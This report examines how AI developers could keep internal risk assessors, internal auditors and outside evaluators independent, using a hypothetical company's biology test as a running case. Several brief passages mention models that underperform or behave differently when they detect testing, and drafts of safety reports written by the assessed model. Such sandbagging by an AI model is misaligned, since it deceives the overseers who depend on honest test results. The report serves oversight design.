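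Larkfield's testers need budget and computing power to run the extra two weeks of trials, and they need access to information to know what to look for. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as internal staff who do similar risk assessments. This is a good benchmark only if the internal staff have good access themselves.

Assessors need authority to delay or escalate if their findings are to have consequences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that, under OpenAI's framework, the leadership could even decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. Such authority belongs on the list, though it is arguably a matter of power rather than independence, because assessors who know that management can ignore them have a reason to save their objections for the worst cases.

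A weakness in one part can cancel strength in another, so direct access to the directors is worth little if the chief executive can dismiss the assessor. In the 12-company comparison, eight frameworks scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven scored 10% or less for functions that can challenge management. The grades measure written commitments from 2025, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

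### The argument for separation

The case for separating assessors from the teams that build and sell the models rests on four premises: those teams gain from a favourable finding, this interest biases their judgement, having people without the interest make the assessment reduces the bias, and the reduction in bias outweighs the loss of the teams' knowledge. Each premise needs its own evidence, because a critic can accept the first two and still reject the conclusion.

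The teams that build a model usually gain from a favorable risk assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists two reasons why developers' own evaluations tend to fall short: misaligned incentives and developers' limited ability to foresee the external risks of their systems. Josephine Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, gives the example of Merck, whose internal studies indicated that its painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart disease. The drug stayed on the market for years. Merck stood to lose from an unwelcome finding, but the case doesn't show whether its scientists misjudged the data or the company failed to act on it.

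Incentives can also lead people to overstate risk. A safety team may get more staff if it finds more danger, and a company may enjoy the publicity when its model turns out to be frighteningly capable. Moving the assessment to a safety department could therefore replace one bias with another. At Larkfield, six weeks before launch, the bias towards understating risk is probably stronger, because a bad result would cost the company two months of sales. The possibility of overstatement is still a good reason to judge safety staff on the quality of their tests and not on how many dangers they report.

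There is strong evidence that interests bias judgement, although it comes from other fields. The closest parallel is an experiment by Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard risk instruments. Some experts believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those on the prosecution's side tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 of a standard deviation, a large effect in psychology. The gap was wider on the instrument that left more to personal judgement.

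When people learn which side they are on also affects their judgment. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of people negotiated over a real $100,000 lawsuit about a motorcycle accident. Each person also privately guessed what the judge had awarded and earned a bonus for accuracy. When people learned their side before reading the evidence, the two sides' guesses differed by about $18,600 on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it afterwards, the difference was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. The bonus did not remove the bias, which seems to have arisen while people were reading.

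Larkfield's testers differ from hired witnesses and litigants in that they work on one model for months, colleagues check their results, and a bad mistake could follow them for the rest of their careers. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research on how conflicts of interest and working conditions affect their judgement. Until that research exists, the forensic result suggests a simple precaution. Larkfield could fix the length of the tests, the tools and the scoring rules before anyone sees a score, which would leave less to judgement when the model reaches 57%.

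It is harder to establish whether separation inside a company weakens the bias, and the best evidence comes from banks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the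 board had higher share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else.

Both studies are observational, and cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, so Larkfield could copy the structure without becoming more cautious. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model as a whole reduces risk. He also reports two criticisms that apply directly to AI companies: risk staff are so close to profit-seekers that they can absorb their attitudes, and they may not realise that they see only what the business chooses to show them. Moving eight testers to another department won't change whom they socialise with at work. Separation probably weakens the bias, but nobody knows by how much.

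The final premise, that the gain from independence outweighs the lost knowledge, has the least evidence. According to Schuett, one past failure of this risk management model was that risk staff lacked the skills to challenge the business. The problem could be worse in AI, where one engineer may be the only person who can tell whether a system is refusing to answer or doesn't know the answer.

However, staff can share knowledge between departments through interviews, shared logs and temporary transfers, while an interest in the launch stays with the person who has it. Some banks rotate staff between business and risk jobs for this reason. The case for independence is therefore stronger for deciding when to stop testing and whether the remaining risk is acceptable than for inventing the tests. Larkfield's engineers should propose ways to elicit the model's knowledge, but they should not decide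 that 57% is the final score.

### How other laws protect internal officers

Legislators have already dealt with employees who must tell their employer unwelcome things. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who monitors how they handle personal data. Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent compliance function. For banks, *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) sets out the position of the chief risk officer. It was published by the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from around the world, and its principles bind banks only where national rules adopt them.

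| Part of independence | GDPR: data protection officer | Digital Services Act: head of compliance | Basel principles: chief risk officer | EU Code: risk executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Other tasks allowed if they create no conflict | Independent of operational functions | No revenue role; in principle no second executive post | No core-business role |
| Reporting line | Highest level of management | Management body | Board or its risk committee | No specific rule |
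| Appointment and removal | No dismissal for doing the job | Removal needs the management body's approval | Board or risk committee approves both; bank discloses a removal publicly | No specific rule |
| Pay | No penalty for doing the job | No specific rule | Board or risk committee approves it | Incentives are one example of a healthy risk culture |
| Budget and computing | Company supplies the necessary resources | Sufficient resources | Board or risk committee approves the budget | Management body oversees resources, including computing power |
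| Information | Timely involvement and access to data operations | No specific rule | All necessary information | Part of the resources that the management body oversees |
| Delay or escalation | Advice and monitoring | May warn the management body | Challenges decisions; has a veto in some banks | No specific rule |

The GDPR also forbids the company from instructing its data protection officer on how to do the job. The EU's Court of Justice explained the purpose of these safeguards in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). A German chipmaker had removed its data protection officer, arguing that the post conflicted with the officer's other role as chair of the works council, which represents employees.

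The court held that the GDPR protects "functional independence", which an employee can have. A country may go further and allow officers to be dismissed only for just cause, but it cannot protect an officer from dismissal if they lack the qualifications or have a conflict of interest. An officer has a conflict if another post has them decide the objectives and methods of the data processing they must review. The court left it to the German judges to apply this test to the facts, and they later decided that the two posts were incompatible. The same test would work well for AI. Someone who decides how Larkfield trains its models, or what it trains them for, should not judge whether the result is safe.

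The Digital Services Act is the closest match in subject matter, because it requires compliance officers to ensure that the platform identifies and reports its systemic risks and takes effective measures against them. The management body must approve the removal of the head of compliance, but where there is a single board, that body can include executives with whom the head has clashed. EU banking law closes this gap by requiring approval from the management body's supervisory side. The European Union's older *Prudential Supervision* provisions gave this protection only to the head of risk management. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024), which member states had to start applying in January 2026, extends it to the heads of compliance and internal audit. The text published by the Council of the European Union also makes these functions independent of senior management and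 lets them warn the supervisory side directly.

Bank regulators address both the dismissal of a chief risk officer and decisions made against the officer's advice. Under the Basel Committee's text, published by the Bank for International Settlements, a bank should discuss its reasons for removing the officer with its supervisor. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Risk Management Function* (2018) rules require the bank to give those reasons immediately. Under India's revised framework, as the accountancy site CAalley describes it, a decision to take a risk against the officer's advice without adequate safeguards must go to the next higher level of authority and then to the board or its risk committee. The officer must also meet the directors every quarter without senior management present.

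According to a footnote in the BIS text, a risk officer who votes to approve a loan may hesitate to criticise it later, so some banks give the officer a veto but no power to approve. Larkfield could likewise limit the vice president to answering "no" or "no objection". The decision to launch would still belong to the people who wanted it, and the vice president would have less to defend if the model later caused trouble.

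### The Code's rule and Measure 8.3

Compared with these safeguards, the Code appears to separate duties well but is weak on nearly all the protections that keep them separate. It explicitly mentions computing power, which suits AI companies better than anything in the older laws. But Measure 8.1 would allow Larkfield's chief executive to appoint the vice president, set their bonus and end the appointment after an unwelcome finding. The risk committee would oversee the process but would not have to approve any of these decisions.

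Measure 8.3 partly fills the gap. Signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture" and take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. Under the measure, signs of such a culture include leaders explaining the framework to staff, people being able to challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. Another sign is that the company encourages unbiased results by setting incentives and giving staff who work on risk assessment enough independence.

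That example applies to staff lower in the company than Measure 8.1 does, since the measure covers the executive but not the eight people who run the biology tests. But it is only an example, and Larkfield could point to its surveys and clear communication while the head of research still decided the testers' promotions. Surveys can also mislead, because staff who have absorbed the company's optimism will truthfully report that they feel free to raise concerns and have none.

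The Code would be better if it moved pay and removal from its list of examples to the conditions for the safe harbour. It could borrow wording from the banking rules, under which the risk committee approves the risk executive's appointment, pay and dismissal, and the company tells the regulator why the executive left. This change would cost Larkfield almost nothing in a year without disputes.

### Four hard cases at Larkfield

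One of the biology testers joined Larkfield early and has a salary of $300,000 and shares worth $4 million. If a bad test result delayed release by two months and the delay cut the share price by 5%, the tester would lose $200,000. A disaster could make the shares worthless, so the tester also has a financial reason to be cautious. But if the tester puts the chance of such a disaster at one in a thousand, the expected loss is only $4,000. The financial incentive to favour release is therefore fifty times as large as the incentive to be cautious.

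The tester has a good reporting line and no product job, but their pay is not independent. Larkfield can still use their work, as long as someone without a large holding decides when to stop testing and signs the assessment. Under the BIS text, banks should set risk staff's pay independently of the business they oversee and judge them mainly on their own objectives. An AI company could pay its senior assessors in cash, or ask them to sell their shares before they take the post. This would be expensive, and some good people would refuse the job. Making assessors wait several years before selling their shares helps less than it seems to, because a very improbable disaster probably won't happen in those years.

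The next case is a vice president who reports to the chief executive. This is normal in banks. In a survey reported in Bank Director's *when do you need a chief risk officer*, 81% of respondents said their chief risk officer reported directly to the chief executive. This reporting line makes the officer independent of the head of lending, or at Larkfield the head of research, but not of the chief executive, who is responsible for both sales and safety and will usually settle conflicts between them.

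The Central Bank of Bahrain (2018) has the risk officer report directly to the board or one of its committees, and administratively to the chief executive. At Larkfield, the chief executive could approve the vice president's holidays and office space, while the risk committee received the assessments unedited and decided on pay and dismissal. An inspector would need to check which matters count as administrative, because if bonuses do, the chief executive keeps most of the influence over the vice president.

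A different problem arises if the vice president's own staff designed the filter on biology questions and now have to evaluate it. They have no product to sell, and they know best where the filter is likely to fail, but they take professional pride in it and may have promised the head of product that it would work. Participants at the workshop summarised in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit that developer, and the same reasoning applies to teams inside one company. The Code makes this conflict quite likely because it assigns "support" and "monitoring" to the same executive, and helping to design a safeguard is an obvious form of support.

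A filter's designers should write down every weakness they know of, and a different group should attack the filter and score the results. Similarly, under the BIS text, bank staff who move into risk jobs should not oversee activities they used to run. If a small company has nobody else with the skill to do the grading, the assessment should disclose that the designers graded their own work, so that the directors can give the score less weight or pay an outsider to repeat the test.

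Finally, the vice president's staff might ask an AI model to draft the assessment. An earlier Larkfield model owns no shares and has no job to lose, so it might appear to pass several of the seven checks. But it fails on separation of duties, because the research department trained it, chose what to reward it for and can change it at any time. The people under assessment have therefore shaped the assessor's judgement, whether or not they meant to. The problem is worse if Larkfield 5 drafts the report on itself. The Code's glossary counts AI models among possible insider threats, and its definition of deception includes a model that underperforms in a test because it has detected the test. A company guarding against that possibility can hardly rely on the model's own summary of the results.

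The assessors can still use AI. A model can search thousands of test logs much faster than eight people, and a second model from another developer could look for errors in the draft. But a human assessor should choose the evidence, trace each important claim back to the raw results and write the conclusion on whether the risk is acceptable. The report should also identify the model and the parts it drafted. Otherwise the directors may not realise that the research department's model wrote most of what they take to be the vice president's judgement.

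### What whistleblower protection adds

All these safeguards depend on somebody noticing when the company breaks them. Suppose the head of product orders a tester to delete the 64% result. If the tester has a protected right to tell the regulator, they can report the order, and the head of product has a reason not to give it. The right therefore supports the rules on removal and escalation even if nobody ever uses it.

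California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a description that closely matches the staff of an assessment body. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates and report to directors every quarter. A salesperson who saw an order to delete an assessment result would fall outside the definition and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

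In the EU, the Code gives another example of a healthy culture, which is that companies do not retaliate against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks. The Code does not replace the EU's separate directive on whistleblowers. The experts who led the drafting thought existing protection had gaps. In a statement published alongside the European Commission's text, they asked for a dedicated channel at the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025.

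According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches of its policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protect them from retaliation, and send complaints about that officer's conduct to directors. It also promised that any non-disparagement agreements, which forbid staff to criticise the company, would not discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

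A tester on a team of eight can't easily stay anonymous. Perhaps ten people could have written a report describing how the score moved from 57% to 64%, and Larkfield's managers would know all of them. The law can compensate a tester who loses their job, but it can't restore the deleted result, make another AI company hire them, or give a regulator enough biologists to understand what the tester has sent.

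Whistleblowing also doesn't help with honest bias. A tester who believes that testing should stop at 57% has nothing to report, and neither do colleagues who agree. The experiments on motivated judgement suggest that this bias will be a more common problem than an order to delete a file. Changing pay, the reporting line and who decides when testing ends can reduce this bias before anyone has done anything wrong.

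## Internal audit of the risk assessment

Larkfield's risk committee is about to receive a report in which the vice president puts the model's score at 57% and judges the remaining risk acceptable. The committee's three directors have other jobs and can't spend two weeks reading test logs. They can rely on internal audit, the company unit that checks whether risk management, controls and decision-making work. It reports to the board, usually through the audit committee, and its head is often called the chief audit executive.

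*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) distinguishes this job from the risk officer's. The risk officer tells the board how high the risk is, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that assessment. At Larkfield, the vice president might report that the model gives amateurs little help with a pathogen, while the head of internal audit reports that the testers stopped too early to show this. The auditors would not make their own estimate of the risk, because if they ran the biology tests themselves, someone else would have to audit that work.

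An outside auditor works for a separate firm and often writes for people who can't see inside the company, such as investors or a regulator. Internal auditors write for the directors, and their reports normally stay confidential. They can follow a problem for months and read records that Larkfield would hesitate to send to another firm, but Larkfield pays their salaries. A company can also hire an outside firm to do its internal audit, as long as the firm's auditors serve the board as in-house auditors would.

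Many writers on AI use "internal audit" more loosely to mean any check by a company's own staff, such as one research team's review of another team's biology test. But if both teams report to the head of research, the review is of little use to the directors.

### How an audit proceeds

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adapts the audit profession's standard method to AI developers. The auditors learn the company's aims and risk appetite, then rank what could go wrong by likelihood and impact. For each serious risk, they trace the steps that would lead to harm and identify the controls along the way, such as a capability test, a filter or an incident team. These controls are candidates for an audit. The chief audit executive proposes a plan, typically for the next twelve months, and the board or one of its committees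 approves it. The head of research may comment on the plan but should not be able to remove items from it, such as an audit of a biology capability test.

Their sample plan allots 100 days to a test for dangerous cyber capabilities, 100 to safety filters and 80 to incident response. If Larkfield's three audit staff each work 220 days a year, these jobs would take 42% of their time, leaving 58% for payroll and all other audit work.

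During fieldwork, the auditors judge both whether a control is well designed and whether people follow it. A rule that lets testers stop as soon as they have a score is a design weakness, even if every tester follows it.

Each finding has a risk rating, an explanation of its likely effect and a recommendation. In one sample finding, a company has deleted conversation records that investigators needed after an incident, and the auditors recommend keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. Management must respond by naming someone responsible for the fix and setting a deadline, and the auditors later check that the fix was made. Managers may reject a recommendation, but the directors see both the finding and the refusal. Internal auditors cannot veto a launch, so the procedure depends on the directors' willingness to act on what they read.

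### Schuett's case and its limits

Schuett begins by arguing that directors depend on executives for information, and that executives may tell them what they want to hear. He gives the example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, reportedly because some members felt that Altman had withheld important information. Schuett accepts that it is hard to tell whether internal auditors would have changed anything.

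Auditors could also find faults in the tests. Developers may never test for some capabilities, and laboratory results may not predict how a model behaves in real use. The people who build a model often run its tests, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Schuett suggests that auditors examine how the company chooses its tests, try to predict later results from early ones, and challenge convenient interpretations of test scores. They could also check whether the company follows its safety framework. Auditors who attend meetings and interview people may notice when compliance is superficial.

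Some of these tasks can weaken the auditors' independence. An auditor who argues in a March meeting that 57% is too close to the threshold has taken part in the decision and can't credibly audit it in June. Larkfield's auditors should attend such meetings as observers and raise any serious objection with the directors.

Schuett also suggests that internal auditors act as a contact point for whistleblowers, though he notes that this is not a typical role for them. An engineer could then describe a dangerous capability to someone independent of management without sending the details outside the company.

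Schuett concedes that audits cause friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and an audit that found flaws in the methods might have added weeks or months. He argues that a delay can also benefit the company, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The Bard example is weak support for auditing catastrophic risk, because investors were reacting to wrong answers, which such an audit would not look for.

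Capture by senior management is a more serious limit. Executives find informal ways to influence auditors, so Schuett considers outside auditors and testers an important complement. The benefits of internal audit also depend on the auditors' skill, and few people know both AI and auditing. He recommends that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. At Larkfield, an auditor who can't judge a biology test would have to rely on the testers' explanations, which would make capture easier.

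Schuett thinks companies should set up an internal audit unit despite these limits, and plan around them. This is persuasive for a company like Larkfield, because a head of internal audit and three staff cost little compared with a delayed launch or a disaster.

### What to audit, who does it, how often and with what access

Schuett leaves open how a developer should set up the unit, and Gomez and colleagues examine the options. An audit can cover the model, the systems around it or the company's governance.

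| Level | What auditors could check at Larkfield | How soon findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the biology test measures what Larkfield 5 can do, and whether the filter blocks dangerous answers | Quickly, as people find new ways around safeguards | High |
| System | Protection of the model's weights, logging, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | Medium |
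| Governance | Who can approve a release, and whether objections reach the directors | Slowest | Low |

An audit at only one level leaves large gaps. Auditors of the monitoring system can establish whether Larkfield would notice a user getting past the filter, but not how often users succeed. Governance audits are the cheapest and can be the most misleading. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies on paper but had left a known software flaw unpatched. Auditing all three levels gives the best protection but costs the most.

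Who should do the audit depends on independence, expertise and secrecy. An in-house team knows the company and works within its existing security, but outsiders may doubt its findings. Recruits from the safety team might also audit controls they recently designed, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. An outside firm can start quickly and has seen other companies' mistakes, but it needs the widest access to Larkfield's secrets and may also want to sell Larkfield consultancy.

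Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed model, in which an in-house chief audit executive is responsible for the plan, methods and reports, and brings in specialists for particular audits. Larkfield's auditors may know a lot about access controls but nothing about growing viruses, so they could hire a virologist for one audit without creating a permanent post. Using specialists also makes the findings more credible to outsiders, and the chief auditor can still reserve the most sensitive material for employees. However, the company has to coordinate two groups and settle who is responsible for each finding. The chief auditor can change the arrangement as the models become more capable. The British bank Monzo changed its own arrangement over time, from outsourcing all its internal audit in 2018 to sharing the work with outsiders, and then to doing most of it in-house by 2024.

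Restricting what the specialists see also weakens their conclusions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to questions about detailed assumptions and did not inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. Reviewers who rely on a company's answers can find flaws in its reasoning much more easily than they can detect false answers.

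More frequent audits give more current findings but take more time from the people being audited. In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so a developer working at that pace would release three between annual audits. Quarterly audits take so much staff time that Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the riskiest areas or the aftermath of an incident. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. If Larkfield ordered one when it finished training, the auditors would report on launch day at the earliest.

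Automated auditing can check logs continuously, although somebody then has to audit the software. A sensible timetable would therefore combine yearly governance audits, more frequent checks of the model tests and continuous checks of system logs. Updating the plan takes few resources, mostly the chief auditor's time, and Gomez and colleagues consider periodic updates during the year the minimum for a frontier developer.

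The more access auditors have, the more they can conclude. Organisation charts and board minutes carry little security risk, but they show only what the company intends to do. Written procedures let auditors judge a control's design, though they could also help an attacker get around the control. To learn whether the control works, auditors need interviews, incident records and often technical material such as raw test results and system logs. Losing the model's weights would be most dangerous, since a thief could run the model without Larkfield's safeguards.

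Companies can reduce the danger with time limits, caps on the number of queries and isolated computers that prevent copying. OpenAI used such limits when it let the testing organisation Apollo Research inspect the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If a company still withholds technical evidence, the auditors should state that they can give only limited assurance and explain why.

### An audit of Larkfield's biology test

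Suppose Larkfield's framework sets four rules for the test. The testers must use the version of the model that will go on sale, test it for fifteen working days with the tools a determined criminal would have, and keep every score. The vice president must then send the assessment to the risk committee unedited. The auditors could turn these rules into the following plan.

| Rule | Records to obtain | People to interview | A possible finding |
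|---|---|---|---|
| Test the version that will go on sale | Digital fingerprints of the tested and released models; log of changes to the training code | Engineer who prepared the release | Research staff trained the model further after the test |
| Test for fifteen days with suitable tools | Run logs, instructions given to the model, tool settings, bookings for computing power | Two testers, separately; head of research | The model had its software tools on only four days |
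| Keep every score | Raw answers, scoring sheets, record of deleted files | Tester who marked the answers | The assessment omits a run that scored 61% |
| Send the assessment unedited | Successive drafts, messages about them, committee minutes | Vice president; chair of the committee | A manager removed a paragraph on uncertainty |

The auditors should collect the logs before the interviews so they can ask about particular days. Suppose the logs show that the model was tested for fifteen days but had software tools on only four. Both testers explain that another team had taken their computing power, and the booking records confirm it. The auditors report a breach of the framework and give it a high rating, because a model without tools probably scores lower than it would with them. They recommend repeating the other eleven days of testing with tools, which would delay the launch by more than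 two weeks. The head of research has to respond before the committee meets.

The directors needed to know whether the 57% score could support the claim that Larkfield 5 is safe enough. The auditors have found that it can't, though they have not found that Larkfield 5 is dangerous.

If the testers followed every rule, the auditors would report compliance, but they might still criticise the framework's design, for example because it does not require anyone with knowledge of pathogens to choose the questions. If the research department refused to hand over the raw answers, the auditors would have to report that they could not confirm the score. A refusal should worry the directors more than a minor breach, and they should find out who refused.

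### Research on internal audit in other industries

Schuett's literature review is mostly favourable to internal audit. Lin and colleagues (2011) and Oussii and Taktak (2018) associate internal audit with stronger internal controls, and Jiang, Messier and Wood (2020) associate it with better financial performance. Carcello and colleagues (2020) link it to a fall in perceived risk. Steinbart and colleagues (2012), whose subject is closer to AI, find that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security.

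Schuett reports the direction of these results but not their size, so Larkfield can't use them to estimate how much an audit would reduce its risk. As with the bank studies of risk officers, the explanation may be that well-run companies have both good controls and good auditors. A fall in perceived risk is reassuring only if the perceptions are accurate, which is in doubt when a company assesses its own models.

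The findings probably apply best to security, record-keeping and compliance with written rules, where AI companies resemble other companies. They apply much less well to judging whether a biology test reveals the full extent of a model's knowledge. Financial auditors work with settled accounting standards, while Schuett notes that no internal audit method exists for frontier AI and that any method might quickly become outdated. Stoel and colleagues (2012), whom he also cites, found that the quality of computer audits depends partly on the auditors' technical competence, so the shortage of people who know both auditing and AI could remove much of the benefit. There will be no direct evidence until researchers can study audit units at AI developers.

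### Which developers have disclosed an internal audit unit

The EU Code calls for assurance by internal audit or an equivalent, but few developers have publicly described an internal audit that covers their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of its 12 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to its "independent internal audit". The framework doesn't make clear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only procedures. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 25% for promising internal audits of compliance. Anthropic also scored 25%, for independent validation of its risk assessments and internal compliance reviews, but it names no audit unit. Google DeepMind scored 10%, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*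 still urged it to establish an independent audit.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 mentions continuing legal and compliance reviews and a yearly assessment of whether the framework is adequate, but no internal audit unit. However, an undated OpenAI job advertisement for a *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* describes an audit team that the company is building "from the ground up". The role covers model governance and emerging AI risks, and includes reporting to executives, regulators and the board. The team could become the unit that Schuett has in mind.

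But the advertisement does not mention the Preparedness Framework, and it lists the job under finance. The directors would need to make sure that the finance chief, who has good reason to care about launch dates, doesn't control the audit plan or the auditors' pay. OpenAI also wants the team to be a "trusted advisor" to the business, which could lead auditors to review controls they had helped design.

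The clearest signs of internal audit at Anthropic concern its accounts. Anthropic's *Head of Business Controls* advertises a post in an existing internal audit team, with a focus on financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on company accounts, as the company prepares to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for that sale on 26 October. A stock market listing may therefore do more than AI law to bring internal auditors into AI companies. The directors could then add dangerous-capability tests to the audit plan, but a team recruited to check revenue figures would need specialist help to judge a test involving pathogens.

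## Outside experts who take part in the assessment

Nobody at Larkfield has worked with a dangerous virus. The testers can score the biology test and the auditors can check that the testers followed the rules, but neither group knows which laboratory steps most amateurs fail at. Larkfield could ask a retired vaccine researcher for advice, pay a biosecurity laboratory to test the model, send the written assessment to a reviewer, or give a specialist a desk and a staff account for three months. Companies tend to call all of these external experts, although the experts need very different access and have different rights over what they find.

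### Adviser, tester, reviewer and embedded specialist

An adviser on threats helps most before testing begins. The vaccine researcher might tell Larkfield that its test questions are too easy to distinguish a beginner from a trained biologist. To give this advice, the researcher needs only the draft questions and a description of the people who might misuse the model. Larkfield owns the advice and can ignore it without telling anyone.

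A tester experiments on the model, either by repeating Larkfield's trial or by using different methods. The laboratory would add new evidence, but it needs access to the version that will go on sale and preferably also to one with few safeguards, with enough time and computing power to test both thoroughly. Whether it may publish the results depends on its contract.

A reviewer reads the assessment and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They might notice that Larkfield has treated its failure to find a danger as proof that there is none. A reviewer can work without access to the model, but needs the unredacted text, the raw results and staff who will answer questions. As with a tester, the contract determines who may publish.

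An embedded specialist works inside the company with almost as much access as an employee. They may notice things that nobody would have put in a report, for instance that the model had access to its software tools on only four of fifteen days. But they rely on Larkfield for their laptop, desk and meeting invitations, and they learn more secrets than any other outsider. Both sides therefore need to agree before the first day on what the specialist may publish.

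The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, classifies outside assessments by their purpose: confirmation, robustness or supplementation. In a confirmation, the assessor repeats the developer's test, reviews its design, or checks the reasoning from the results to the decision. Assessors rarely repeat everything and concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, so Larkfield's score of 57% against a threshold of 60% is an obvious candidate. Repeating the test could expose a coding error, a biased scoring method, or a score that changes when someone rewords the instructions. However, the assessor needs a nearly identical model and the exact instructions and scoring rules, and the model may still answer differently the second time. Reviewing the test's design requires fewer resources and works best early, while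 Larkfield can still change the questions, but it would miss a coding error.

Assessors check robustness by using methods they choose themselves or by attacking the safeguards as a criminal would. If the laboratory reaches the same conclusion as Larkfield using a different method, both results become more credible.

Supplementation means providing skills or staff that the company lacks. A virologist who designs Larkfield's biology test adds expertise but doesn't check anything, because the result is still Larkfield's own work. This difference matters for disclosure because California's law requires Larkfield to describe how far third-party evaluators took part. Larkfield could, carelessly or deliberately, make the contribution of a virologist who wrote twelve questions sound like an independent check.

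### Facts, arguments and hidden evidence

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates generating facts from analysing evidence. For example, a laboratory generates a fact when it records a score of 57% on the biology test, and a reviewer analyses evidence when considering whether that score justifies the launch. He thinks the two tasks need quite different skills, and doubts that one organisation should do both. He also suspects that when the risks are greatest, outsiders will generate only a small share of the facts that matter and companies will report the rest. If so, even an excellent reviewer will base most of the argument on Larkfield's own records, which is another reason to have internal auditors check them.

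He also asks whether a published conclusion rests on facts that the report leaves out. He calls this evidence-laundering, though he doesn't mean it as an insult. The missing facts may be the company's secrets, as in METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, or the assessor's, as in tests for dangerous capabilities by METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Testers have a good reason to keep their questions secret, since a later model could otherwise learn the answers in training. An assessor who uses only public evidence lets readers check all of it but sees much less of the company.

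Assessors must also decide what to do when a company withholds information. Making a best guess lets a company with something bad to hide gain by staying silent, but assuming the worst may lead insiders who know better to dismiss the result. AI Lab Watch, a project that graded developers, marked Google down on security because it had disclosed little, which made the ratings less credible to some staff at Google DeepMind. Larkfield's reviewer could partly avoid this problem by giving a best estimate and listing every refused request beside it.

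Outside experts also have to decide whether to make companies easy to compare. Rankings put pressure on the worst performers but make all companies more reluctant to share secrets. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than companies had given in earlier outside evaluations. METR deliberately made it very hard to compare the four. Giving up comparisons was probably reasonable in a report on the industry's overall risk, but such a report would be of little use to a regulator deciding whether Larkfield 5 is safe enough.

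### When the EU Code requires outside testing

Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code covers testers, not advisers or reviewers. Besides running its own evaluations, a signatory must have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risk as part of the full assessment before launch.

Under the European Commission's definition of "independent external", evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. They must also be otherwise free from the developer's control when they reach conclusions or make recommendations, which includes having contractual safeguards and suitable policies on conflicts of interest. A laboratory would not qualify if it got most of its income from Larkfield, or if its contract let Larkfield rewrite its conclusions.

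To qualify, outside evaluators need significant expertise in the particular danger, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The company must give them the adequate access, information, time and other resources that Appendix 3.4 requires for its own test teams. It may run background checks on people who could access an unreleased model's weights.

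A signatory must not store or analyse what evaluators type into the model, or the model's answers, without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise Larkfield could train its next model on the laboratory's questions, or prepare a rebuttal before the laboratory had finished. Many companies record conversations to catch misuse, and a tester's repeated questions about pathogens can look like misuse. To comply, Larkfield would have to switch off recording for the laboratory's account or get permission to keep it on.

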